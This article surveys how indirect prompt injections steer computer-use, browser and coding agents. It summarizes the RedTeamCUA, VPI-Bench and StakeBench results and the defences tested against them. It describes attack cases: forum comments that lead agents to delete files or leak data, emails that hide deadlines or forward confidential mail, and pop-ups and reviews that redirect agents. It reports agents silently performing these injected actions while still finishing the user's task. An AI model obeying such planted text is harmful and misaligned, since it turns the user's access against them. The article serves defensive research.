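# Computer-use and coding agents: how easily injected content steers their tool calls

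## What computer-use and coding agents are, and which tools they can call

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model that pursues a goal over many steps, acting on its environment and observing the result. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sets four conditions for an agent: it perceives its environment, keeps state from one turn to the next, makes and carries out plans, and changes the environment through tools or messages to other agents. A chatbot that only answers questions does not meet the last condition.

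A computer-use agent (CUA) operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and often has a command line as well. A browser agent works only inside a web browser. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands in a software repository, the collection of files that make up a program. All these agents read text written by strangers, such as web pages, incoming email, forum comments and the notes that come with a downloaded program. Someone can plant an instruction in that text, and an agent that follows it uses its user's access to do something the user never wanted. Security researchers call the planted instruction an indirect prompt injection.

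### From previews to everyday tools

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made computer use available to developers in October 2024. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, in January 2025. To test the most advanced computer-use agents, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) used only these two companies' models in *RedTeamCUA*. The strongest open-source agent they could obtain struggled to open files or reach the right web page.

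OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) notes that plenty of useful work has to be done through dashboards, admin panels and web forms that have no interface for other programs. An agent that can look at the screen and click can still use them.

The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, reached developers' machines in 2025. That November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and moved its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, from a research preview to a beta for all Max plan subscribers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with AI agents.

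During 2026, computer use moved from specialized models to general-purpose ones. OpenAI shut down its preview computer-use model on July 23, according to Browserless' *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*, and its general-purpose models now do the same work. Coding agents and computer-use agents have also begun to merge. Anthropic offers a research preview in which Claude Code writes a Mac application, compiles it, launches it, clicks through every button and takes a screenshot of the result in one conversation.

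### The agent loop

A language model cannot click a button or open a file. It takes in text and images and produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, does everything else, in a cycle:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and its arguments.
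3. The harness carries out the call on a real or virtual machine and captures the result, such as a screenshot or the output of a command.
4. The harness adds that result to the model's context, the running record of everything the model has to work from, and sends the record back.
5. The model returns another call, or it answers the user and the cycle stops.

Anthropic and OpenAI document this cycle in nearly the same way. Anthropic's reference page, *Computer use tool*, includes sample code that stops after ten rounds unless the developer sets another limit. OpenAI's *Computer use* says the harness "acts as the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

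Anthropic's sample code sends the whole record back to the model on every round. A web page that the agent read in round two is therefore still in the model's input in round nine, when the agent may be doing something different. An injection on that page could take effect then, even if it had no effect when the agent first read it.

Each cycle can also now include several actions. OpenAI's preview tool returned one action per call, while its current tool returns a list. A single response from Anthropic's models can include a click, some typing and a screenshot. This saves time, but Anthropic warns that a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn. A developer who wants a person to confirm important actions should put the check before each action in the batch.

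### The tools and their arguments

Anthropic's computer-use set has 17 tools, most of them for controlling the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's has nine actions. Coding agents have different tools, and Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists those built into Claude Code. Both kinds of agent can also use connectors, which are tools that reach an outside service such as a mailbox. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. The connector rows below are examples, because each supplier picks its own names and arguments.

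| Tool | Sample arguments | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | none | Returns a picture of the whole display |
| Click | coordinate: [512, 742] | Presses the left mouse button at that point |
| Type | text: "pictures of cats" | Enters the text wherever the keyboard focus is |
| Scroll | direction: down; amount: 3; coordinate: [500, 400] | Turns the mouse wheel three notches |
| Shell command | command: `npm run test` | Runs the command and returns its output |
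| File edit | a file's path; the old text; the new text | Replaces the old text with the new |
| Web fetch | the address of an installation guide | Returns the page's content |
| Email connector | search: unread messages since Monday | Returns the matching messages |
| Calendar connector | title: "Budget review"; start: Thursday 15:00 | Creates the event |
| Code-host connector | pull request: 118; comment: "Tests pass" | Posts the comment under the user's name |

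A mouse click has the same form as the other tool calls, a name followed by arguments, but it reveals less about its effect. A call to send an email names the action, while a click at [512, 742] may open a browser or confirm a payment, depending on what is at that spot on the screen. A harness that receives only the coordinates can't distinguish the two, so to block payments it has to identify the button being clicked.

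A shell command, by contrast, is easy to read, but its single argument can start any program on the machine, or several in a row. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that code generated by an agent can reach the files, credentials and network of the environment it runs in. Claude Code also passes up to about 30,000 characters of a successful command's output directly into the model's context, and most of that text may come from someone else's package.

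When a user is logged in to a bank or mail service in a browser, the service identifies them by the open session and treats the agent's clicks as the user's own. The agent can therefore read a message and forward it without entering another password. Anthropic cautions developers that using applications behind a login raises the risk of harm from prompt injection. It also says browser agents are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or embedded document could carry an injection, and because an attacker could exploit actions such as navigating, filling in forms, clicking and downloading.

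### Permissions

A tool call is only a request. The harness can carry it out, refuse it, or hold it until the user approves.

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read and search files inside the project without asking. It needs approval to edit a file or run a shell command, except for a built-in set of read-only commands. Users can also write their own rules. For example, a user can allow `Bash(npm run *)`, which covers commands that begin with `npm run`, and deny `Read(~/secrets/**)`, which covers everything in that folder. On three of Anthropic's paid plans, however, sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier makes most of these approval decisions instead of the user.

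OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate layers of control in Codex. A sandbox limits what commands can technically do, and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask before continuing. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the current project, but it asks before editing anything outside the project or using the network. Network access is off by default, so a command that reads a password file does much less damage because it has nowhere to send the contents. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets among the risks of turning network access on.

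These defaults have gaps. Codex always asks for approval before a connector performs an action that the connector labels as destructive, so the protection depends partly on whoever wrote the connector. Users can route approvals to a second AI agent, but it reviews only actions that already needed approval. One setting turns off both the sandbox and the approvals, though OpenAI marks it as not recommended.

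For computer use, OpenAI advises developers to sort actions by risk. The user should take over for the last step of a password change. The agent should ask the user immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, makes a payment or runs newly downloaded software. Approval in the original request can be enough for the agent to log in to a site that the user asked it to visit. An agent that has these rules only in its written instructions can still break them. More recent guidance from OpenAI tells developers to enforce such controls in the code that executes the call.

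Even a well-placed approval prompt can be hard to judge, because it shows what action the agent proposes but often not why. A request to install a package looks the same whether the user's task requires the package or the agent is following a stranger's comment.

### A harmless example: summarising an inbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's unread email. Its mail connector can list messages, open them, mark them as read and send new ones. There are three unread messages, all harmless. The table shows everything that enters the model's context, in order.

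| What enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions: act as a mail assistant, and ask before sending anything | The developer |
| Descriptions of the four mail tools | The developer, or the supplier of the connector |
| The request: "Summarise my unread email" | The user |
| A call to list unread messages | The model |
| Three senders' names and subject lines | Strangers |
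| Three calls, each to open one message | The model |
| A colleague's note that Thursday's meeting has moved to 15:00, with a request to confirm by noon | A stranger |
| A supplier's reminder that an invoice falls due on the 30th | A stranger |
| A shop's newsletter about a sale | A stranger |
| A summary that mentions the new time, the noon deadline and the invoice, and passes over the sale | The model |

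"Stranger" here means anyone other than the user and the developer. This includes the colleague, whom the user knows but who has no more right than the shop to give the agent orders. Of the ten lines in the table, the user wrote only one and strangers wrote four, more than anyone else. The strangers' share would grow if the inbox were fuller.

Nothing went wrong, and the agent's four calls only read data. But it also had tools for sending messages and marking them as read, which the task didn't need. Dziemian and colleagues built one of their test scenarios on an inbox much like this one. In it, a fake marketing email contains an injection meant to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Anthropic describes a variant in which white-on-white text in what looks like a vendor's enquiry is meant to make the agent forward confidential messages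 to an outside address. In both cases, the user gets a normal-looking result.

### Why the model can take data for instructions

Each line in the table has an author, but the model receives all the lines as one long sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words and images. Markers in the sequence show where each message begins and what role it has. The model has learned in training to give these roles different weight, but its architecture doesn't force it to.

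The markers that show where content came from can also be minimal. In Anthropic's format, tool results go back to the model in a message with the role "user", the same role that carries the person's own request, and an inner label identifies them as tool results. Screenshots are marked even less clearly, because the browser's own buttons, the text of an email and an advertisement all arrive in a single image, and the model can only infer the boundaries between them from the layout.

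Databases once had a similar weakness, because programs pasted a visitor's input into the text of a command. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and values separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) compares processing untrusted text with a model to running arbitrary code on a computer, and argues that connecting models to outside sources blurs the line between data and instructions.

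Users often want an agent to act on what strangers wrote, so training the model to ignore every instruction that doesn't come from the user would make it less useful. A coding agent that installs a program, for example, should follow the installation notes. Liao and colleagues chose such tasks for their tests, including looking up how to set up unfamiliar software and then doing it, because the agent cannot complete them without acting on what it finds online. The agent should follow a stranger's steps only as far as they serve the user's request, which takes judgement. Even the colleague's request to confirm by noon is an instruction. If the user asks for a summary, the agent should report the request, but if the user had said "deal with my email", a reply might have been appropriate.

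Developers train their models to resist injections and add safeguards such as classifiers that scan what the tools return. Other designs separate trusted and untrusted data outside the model. Anthropic still warns developers that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in web pages or images, even when they conflict with the developers' instructions. In a review of 116 papers, Chu traces every surveyed attack on the tool-execution layer to one cause, "principal trust inversion", in which the agent treats an outsider's text as if it came from a principal, a party on whose behalf it acts.

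### Direct injection, indirect injection and misuse

In the earliest prompt injections, users typed text designed to get around an application's restrictions or extract its hidden instructions. This is called direct injection, and it mainly threatens the developer.

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions placed in data that an application is likely to retrieve while serving someone else. The attacker never has to interact with the application. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. An attacker can put the instructions on a public web page or in a code library, or send them directly to the victim, for example by email. The person harmed is usually the user, who has done nothing wrong.

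Text that a user copies from a website into a request is hard to classify, because the user sent it but someone else wrote it. OpenAI advises developers to classify text by who wrote it, so what the user typed counts as intent, while pasted text and uploaded files count as third-party content and never as permission.

Misuse by the user is a different problem from injection. If an agent complies with a request to write malware, the user gets what they wanted, the agent has not been deceived about whose wishes it is serving, and the people at risk are third parties. The defence is for the model to refuse its own user, which does nothing against an instruction planted in an honest user's inbox. Chu leaves misuse out of the survey because it has a separate literature.

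### How researchers count success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Its meaning depends heavily on what counts as one attack.

Attempt-level ASR is the share of tries that succeed. Dziemian and colleagues report this rate, as does Anthropic for its browser agent. In Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker gets 100 tries in each environment, and the published rate is a percentage of attacks, not environments. Scenario-level ASR is the share of test scenarios in which at least one try succeeds. Liao and colleagues run each example three times and count it as a success for the attacker if any run succeeds.

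The same results can look very different under the two measures. Suppose researchers make 50 attempts at each of 20 scenarios, 1,000 in all, and 30 attempts succeed, spread across eight scenarios. Attempt-level ASR is then 3%, while scenario-level ASR is 40%.

Scenario-level ASR also climbs with the number of tries. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be

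1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The chance of at least one success is 49% after three tries if *p* is 20%, and 63% after a hundred tries if *p* is 1%. Real attempts don't fit the formula exactly, because injections succeed immediately in some scenarios and never in others. An adaptive attacker, who revises each injection based on the model's last response, may also improve with practice. The formula is still a good reason to distrust any scenario-level figure reported without the number of tries.

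Researchers also define a successful attack differently. Liao and colleagues use scripts that check whether the harm occurred, such as whether a file is gone. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent performs the harmful action and gives no sign of it in its final answer to the user. This is harder for an attacker to achieve, so it lowers the success rate.

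Neither version of ASR counts cases in which the agent starts on the injected task but fails to complete it. Liao and colleagues therefore introduced the attempt rate, the share of cases in which the agent starts on the injected task, whether or not it completes it. "Attempt" here refers to the agent's attempt, not the attacker's as in attempt-level ASR. A second language model reads the record of each run and judges whether the agent tried. For example, an agent that collects a private file but cannot find the upload button counts toward the attempt rate but not the ASR. Liao and colleagues regard such failures as poor evidence of safety, because a more capable agent would find the button.

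## RedTeamCUA: from a web page to the operating system

Suppose a user asks a computer-use agent to install a Python package by following a forum post. The agent reads the post in a browser, opens a terminal and runs the installation command. If an attacker has planted an injection in the comments, the agent might use the same terminal to delete files on the user's computer. The attacker needs only permission to comment on the forum.

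Liao and colleagues built RedTeamCUA to test this route because earlier test environments usually covered only the web or only the desktop. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on a forum and a code-hosting site, with no local computer for an attack to damage. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, gives agents a complete desktop, but its browser reaches the live internet, where a test attack could harm real people. The OS-Harm benchmark included attacks that crossed from the web to the desktop, but it kept the browser connected to the live internet and relied on a language model to judge whether an attack had worked. An injection that fools the agent may also fool that model.

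### The test environment

RedTeamCUA runs the agent on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that Liao and colleagues took from OSWorld. The machine uses the Ubuntu operating system, and its browser connects to three websites the researchers host themselves: a forum similar to Reddit, the document-sharing service ownCloud, and Rocket.Chat, a workplace chat program similar to Slack. An agent can leak files or damage the machine without affecting anyone outside the test.

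Before each test, scripts write the injection into the website's database and put the files it targets on the virtual machine. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a comment box, and knows nothing about the user or the agent. Each site contains one injection, and every injection follows the same handwritten template.

Some design choices help the attacker. An injection that targets a file includes the file's name, which a real attacker would have to guess. Liao and colleagues defend this by saying that names such as `contacts.csv` are common, that some system files exist on every machine, and that a script can't check for success without a definite target. The agents' standing instructions also include the computer's password so that the agents can run administrator commands. Without it, some attacks, such as deleting a protected system folder, would be harder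 or impossible.

### Nine tasks, 24 goals and 864 cases

The benchmark starts with nine tasks a user might reasonably want done, three on each website. They involve installing software, changing system settings or setting up a project. In one, the agent asks an IT specialist over chat how to make Vim the default text editor, then makes the change. In another, it downloads a dataset by following a guide stored on ownCloud.

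Liao and colleagues then wrote 24 goals for the attacker, grouped under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that computer security traditionally aims to protect.

| Class | What the attack harms | Number of goals | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The secrecy of the user's data | 5 | Send a private file to the attacker by chat, shared storage or a public post |
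| Integrity | The accuracy and completeness of data | 14 | Delete a family photo; alter a list of contacts; lock a file with a password |
| Availability | The user's ability to use the machine | 5 | Fill up the disk; open many programs at once; stop a remote-login service |

RedTeamCUA classifies each attack by its immediate effect. Deleting a folder of security settings counts as an attack on integrity, even though it may later let an intruder in or stop the machine from working.

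Pairing every task with every goal gives 9 × 24 = 216 scenarios. The user's instruction can be general (install this package with the help of that post) or specific (the same request, plus which installation tool to use). The attacker's goal can appear in the injection as plain language or as code. With these variations, there are 216 × 2 × 2 = 864 cases.

### Starting at the injection, or starting from the beginning

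The scripts that check for harm run after the agent finishes and examine only the outcome, so they work whatever steps the agent took.

In the main tests, Liao and colleagues use prepared actions to bring the agent to the page with the injection, then give it ten steps. This avoids counting an agent that gets lost on the way as having resisted the injection. Because a real user's agent has to find the page itself, they also ran 50 cases from the beginning, with up to 50 steps each, in what they call the end-to-end setting.

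Liao and colleagues chose those 50 cases because attacks had succeeded on them most often in the main tests. A 50% end-to-end ASR therefore doesn't mean that attacks would succeed in half of all 864 cases, and it is not directly comparable with the main results.

### What happened at the page

The main results, both ASR and attempt rate, are scenario-level, with three runs of each case.

| Agent | ASR | Attempt rate |
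|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general version | 41.4% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general version | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 74.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Operator, without checks | 30.9% | 47.8% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 14.1% |

The general versions control the computer by writing short Python programs, while the computer-use versions have tools built for controlling it. The Claude figures below are for the computer-use versions.

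Operator has two rows because it can pause to ask the user's permission for critical actions or to warn of a suspected injection. For the 7.6% row, Liao and colleagues assumed that the user would stop the attack at either kind of pause. For the row "without checks", they assumed an inattentive user who lets everything through, and the ASR was four times as high. Much of Operator's lead over the other agents therefore depends on its user paying attention.

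The published results also include the share of cases in which the attack worked at least twice and the share in which it worked in all three runs, which is enough to calculate an attempt-level ASR. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attacks worked at least once in 42.9% of cases, at least twice in 32.5%, and in all three runs in 21.6%. The average of those three figures, about 32%, is the share of single runs in which the attack succeeded. The same calculation gives about 3% for Operator.

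Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked in all three runs on about a fifth of the cases and failed in all three on more than half. If every run had carried the same independent 32% risk, attacks would have worked in all three runs on only about 3% of cases, and at least once on about 69%. For these agents, a user's risk depends heavily on which injection the agent encounters, and repeating the same injection adds less risk than it would if runs were independent.

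### Attempts that came to nothing

The gap between attempt rate and ASR is widest for confidentiality attacks. On the forum and ownCloud, none succeeded against any of the seven agents, although GPT-4o attempted 88% of the forum attacks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 53%. To steal a file, the agent has to open it, copy the contents, return to the website and post or upload them. On Rocket.Chat, where the agent only has to send a message, GPT-4o attempted every theft and completed 30%.

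Integrity attacks are often much simpler, since a single command can delete a file. GPT-4o attempted 94% of those on ownCloud and completed 91%.

Evtimov and colleagues had found much the same thing with web agents and called it "security by incompetence". In their tests, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. A low attack success rate (ASR) can therefore come from agents that resist injections or from agents that follow them but fail to complete the attack.

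The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted fewer attacks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (64% against 74%) but completed more of them (43% against 31%). Which model was safer therefore depends on whether we judge by willingness to follow injections or by the damage done.

Extra skill could add only limited harm in these tests. If each agent had completed every attack it attempted and attempted no others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ASR would have risen from 43% to 64%, and Operator's from 8% to 14%.

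Lack of skill may not explain all of this gap, though. The language model that judged attempts also counted agents that only showed an intention to pursue the attacker's goal, so an agent that changed its mind could count as having tried. The ten-step limit may also matter. Liao and colleagues found that it often left misled agents too few steps to finish the user's own task, and an agent attempting a long theft could run out of steps in the same way.

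### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6

In their conference abstract, Liao and colleagues reported an end-to-end ASR of up to 50%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The March 2026 version of the paper adds newer Claude models and gives the outcome of individual tasks, which the researchers classified by reading the runs. Readers can calculate from these outcomes how many agents reached the injection, how many of those acted on it, and how many of those finished.

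| Agent | Tasks | Reached the injection | Acted on it | Finished the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, without checks | 50 | 39 | 23 | 21 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 35 | 32 | 25 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50 | 39 | 30 | 24 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 44 | 39 | 38 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The row for Sonnet 4.5 is the least certain because the agent stopped suddenly in ten tasks and the published outcomes don't account for three more. The table counts all 13 as tasks in which the agent reached the injection but didn't act on it.

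Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 acted on injections almost equally often once they reached them, 91% and 89% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the injection in 15 tasks and didn't finish seven of the attacks it began, while Opus 4.5 failed to reach it in two tasks and left one attack unfinished. The ASR rose from 50% to 83% almost entirely because Opus 4.5 was the more capable agent. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that weak agents had been failing to carry out attacks because they lacked skill.

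Opus 4.6 is an exception to the pattern. It reached the injection in all 50 tasks and began the attack in only 25, but it completed every attack it began, so a lack of skill did not lower its ASR. In the other 25 tasks, it identified the injection as an attack while reasoning about what to do and continued with the user's task. Opus 4.5 did this in only three tasks. If Opus 4.6 had acted on injections as often as Opus 4.5, its ASR would have been about 89%.

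So greater skill raises the ASR if the model's readiness to follow injections stays the same, but that readiness differed between these two models. A model may get better at recognising attacks because its developer trains it to, or because it reasons more carefully about what it reads. In the second case, recognising attacks is a skill, so it is misleading to treat "capability" as a single quantity that only helps the attacker.

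Operator's results also suggest that clumsiness doesn't explain every failed attack. Without its checks, Operator ignored the injection in 16 tasks, more than the 13 in which it got lost or failed to finish. Its ASR was 42%, down from 94% on the same 50 cases when the test started at the page. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop largely to limited capability. Some drop was likely anyway, because they had picked these cases for their high success rates, which tend to fall when cases picked that way are repeated.

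With only 50 tasks per agent, a difference of ten percentage points could easily be chance. The rise to 83% is less likely to be chance, even though Opus 4.5's rate covers 46 tasks instead of 50. If the attack had failed on all four missing tasks, the rate would still have been 76%.

When an attack succeeded end to end against Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Operator, the agent also completed the user's task every time. The user would have found the package installed as requested, with no sign in that result that a file was missing.

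Five of the eight models in these two sets of tests are now out of service. Anthropic scheduled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's retirement for October 2025. Its *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates of February 19, 2026 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and November 30, 2026 for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 left Anthropic's developer platform on June 15, 2026, according to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, and OpenAI shut down the model tested as Operator in July 2026. On November 23, Anthropic told developers it would retire Opus 4.5.

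Later models do much better against the original injection. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, ran it on 50 randomly chosen forum cases and counted an attack only if the agent also finished the user's task. The ASR was 16% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Opus 4.8 and 0% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 16% doesn't contradict the 50% that Liao and colleagues found for Opus 4.6, because Liao and colleagues used cases where attacks had already worked well. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, also recorded no successes in 140 multi-step browser attacks on two newer models.

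These low rates fit the idea that developers can make agents both more capable and harder to mislead. But the template has been public since 2025, and newer models may resist it partly because they recognise that style of attack. Xiong and colleagues succeeded more often against all three models when they adapted the injections to each one.

### Simple defences

Liao and colleagues also tried several defences on the same 50 high-risk cases, including two detectors that look for injections in what the agent is about to read. The classifier from LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of security tools, flagged none of the 50 pages. Liao and colleagues suggest that it had learned to spot openly malicious prompts, while these injections blend into ordinary installation advice. PromptArmor, which asks a general language model to look for injections, did best with GPT-4o reading screenshots, where it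 detected 30%. With GPT-4.1 reading the same screenshots, it detected 2%. When the models read the page as text instead, it detected 28% with GPT-4.1 and 8% with GPT-4o. A developer therefore could not safely assume that a detector that works with one model or format will work with another.

A more effective defense was to warn the agent, in its standing instructions, that web pages might contain malicious instructions and to tell it to keep to the user's original request. This cut the ASR by nearly half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Operator without checks. But the rates had started at 100% and 94%, so about half of the attacks still worked.

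Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, attempted the attack in 52% of cases and completed it in 32%. It finished only 68% of the users' own tasks, so its lower attack success rate may be partly due to the same lack of skill that kept other agents' rates down. The attempt rate is therefore a better measure of how well its training worked.

Operator's pauses were the most effective protection in the main paper, lowering its end-to-end ASR from 42% to 10%. They interrupted 33 of the 50 tests, 30 with a warning about a suspected injection and three with a request for permission. The 10% figure assumes that the user stops the attack every time. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) had a second model, rather than the user, check each action before it ran, which cut the ASR for Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 6%.

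Giving the agent a text description of the screen alongside the screenshot lowered the ASR for some models. In the main tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR fell from 31% to 16%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 43% to 39%, and Operator's rose slightly. The extra text also made the agents worse at the users' tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 84% of them with it, compared with 96% from screenshots alone.

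The user's wording also affected the ASR. Operator without checks had an ASR of 41% with general instructions and 21% with specific ones. The biggest difference came when users asked the agent only to find the right command and report it, so that they could run it themselves. The ASR then fell to zero for both Claude models and to about 1% for Operator without checks, but GPT-4o still carried out the attack in 37% of these cases.

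## VPI-Bench and StakeBench: instructions placed on web pages

Every injection in RedTeamCUA follows the same template, so it provides little evidence of how the page affects an attack. Two other benchmarks vary the page more. VPI-Bench puts injections in pop-ups, chat messages and emails, and StakeBench puts them in an online shop's product reviews.

### The screen as a channel

A browser renders a page's code as a picture, and the two can contain different words. If an advertisement is an image with text drawn into it, the code holds only the address of the image file, so an agent that reads only the code misses the text. White text on a white background is in the code but invisible on the screen, so an agent that works only from screenshots misses it. Many agents use both the code and screenshots.

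A filter that scans only a page's code can't find an injection inside an image, and a filter that reads the injected text may still miss the injection. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), text detectors missed almost all the injections in pop-ups, while GPT-4o flagged 75% of the screenshots that contained them. A pop-up changes how the page looks, which is detectable in a screenshot but not in a line of text. The best text detectors did better on explicit instructions that blended in with the page's appearance. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes a detector that uses only the screenshot. It checks for unusually low variation in the image and extracts the visible text to find wording that calls for an action.

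*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) reports an early test of this channel. On average, agents clicked on a malicious pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. That average is over steps, not tasks, and it assumes the attacker knows the user's request. When a language model had to guess the request from the screen, the rate fell to about a third. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups reduced the click rate by no more than a quarter.

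### VPI-Bench: 306 cases on five imitated platforms

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built *VPI-Bench* to follow attacks beyond the first click. It uses imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The injection appears in a pop-up on the first three sites and arrives as a message on the other two. The user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest pair of glasses or a summary of the news, and then leaves the agent unsupervised.

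The attacker knows nothing about the user's request or the agent, and can place only content that a seller, advertiser or message sender could place. The attacker tries to make the agent upload a private file, copy its contents into a form, delete or change files, or run commands. Of the 306 cases, 219 are for computer-use agents and mostly involve files on the local machine. The other 87 are for browser agents and mostly involve files in a Google Drive account.

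Three language models read the record of each run and vote on whether the agent attempted the injected task and whether it completed it. Cao and colleagues checked this method against 100 runs they labelled by hand. The majority vote matched their labels on attempts in 98% of these runs and on completion in 95%. The method is still less direct than RedTeamCUA's scripts.

Each cell below gives the attempt rate followed by the ASR, in percent. Both are attempt-level figures, averaged over three runs of every case.

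| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 / 4 | 18 / 12 | 1 / 0 | 54 / 51 | 46 / 45 |
| Computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48 / 32 | 59 / 37 | 19 / 17 | 59 / 46 | 38 / 37 |
| Browser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 96 | 23 / 17 | 42 / 37 |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 96 | 80 / 77 | 57 / 50 |
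| Browser, GPT-4o | 100 / 88 | 100 / 84 | 95 / 49 | 67 / 60 | 45 / 40 |

Three more browser agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, also attempted nearly every attack on the first three sites.

The figures in VPI-Bench's abstract, 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents, are the highest attack success rates for any combination of model and platform. The highest attempt rate for a computer-use agent was 59%. Some of these figures are based on few cases. The 51% comes from Messenger, which has only 13 cases for computer-use agents, and represents 20 successes in 39 runs.

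As in RedTeamCUA, some agents tried to carry out the injected instructions but failed. GPT-4o attempted 95% of the attacks on the BBC site and completed about half. UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate screens, attempted 79% of the Amazon attacks and completed none.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more vulnerable to pop-ups than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though slightly less vulnerable to messages. On Booking.com, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the injection as an attack in 64% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 17%. Both did so in fewer than 16% of the email cases. Requests are normal in email, but a pop-up asking for a private file is out of place on a news site.

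#### Why the browser agents did worse

Cao and colleagues attribute the gap between browser and computer-use agents to Anthropic's defences, which their conference slides list as training against malicious instructions and a classifier that detects injections. But the training is part of the model, so the browser agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet had it too, and attacks on that agent still succeeded every time on Amazon. That leaves the classifier, which should have helped the computer-use agent on every platform. On Messenger, though, attacks on the same model succeeded 46% of the time when it ran as a computer-use agent and 17% of the time when it ran as a browser agent.

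The two groups also faced different attacks and may have received the injections differently. The computer-use agents worked from screenshots, but a browser agent could also read the injected words in the page's code. The classifier may well have helped, but these results don't isolate its effect. The 100% figure also can't be treated as a measure of attacks through the screen alone.

#### Warnings in the standing instructions

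Cao and colleagues then added a warning to the standing instructions of four agents, telling them to disregard anything on the screen that didn't serve the user's request. Attack success rates fell for some combinations of agent and platform and rose for others, with no significant effect overall. A similar warning reduced attack success more in RedTeamCUA, but it was tested on cases where attacks had succeeded almost every time, which left much more room for improvement. The warnings didn't come close to stopping the attacks in either study.

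### StakeBench: reviews that redirect a shopping agent

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced StakeBench in *Who Pays the Price?* to study who is harmed when an injection works. An agent can harm its user by buying the wrong product, or a seller by posting a false review. The tests take place in OneStopMarket, a working imitation of an online shop. For indirect injections, the attacker can write reviews, set their ratings and edit a seller's product information, but can't change the rest of the page.

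The benchmark applies 22 attack templates to 12 product categories, giving 264 cases. Wang and colleagues ran each case three times on four agents, for a total of 3,168 runs. Nine of the templates put the injection in the user's own request, as a reference point, so only 1,872 of the runs test indirect injection. GPT-5, one of the tested models, also judges the results. Human annotators checked half the runs and agreed with its verdict on attack success 91% of the time.

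The agents combine two harnesses with two models. NanoBrowser is a browser extension that divides planning and navigation between separate modules, while BrowserUse runs everything in a single loop. The overall ASR for indirect injection ranged from 41.67% to 68.59%. The table also includes results for five of the 13 indirect templates, each with 36 runs per agent. All figures are attempt-level ASRs.

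| What the injected review aims at | GPT-5, NanoBrowser | GPT-5, BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash, NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash, BrowserUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias the agent's assessment of a product | 100% | 100% | 94% | 75% |
| Buy the attacker's preferred product | 83% | 100% | 64% | 64% |
| Change the delivery address | 17% | 89% | 83% | 86% |
| Place several orders instead of one | 0% | 67% | 36% | 14% |
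| Post the user's personal details publicly | 0% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| All 13 indirect templates | 41.67% | 52.99% | 68.59% | 53.85% |

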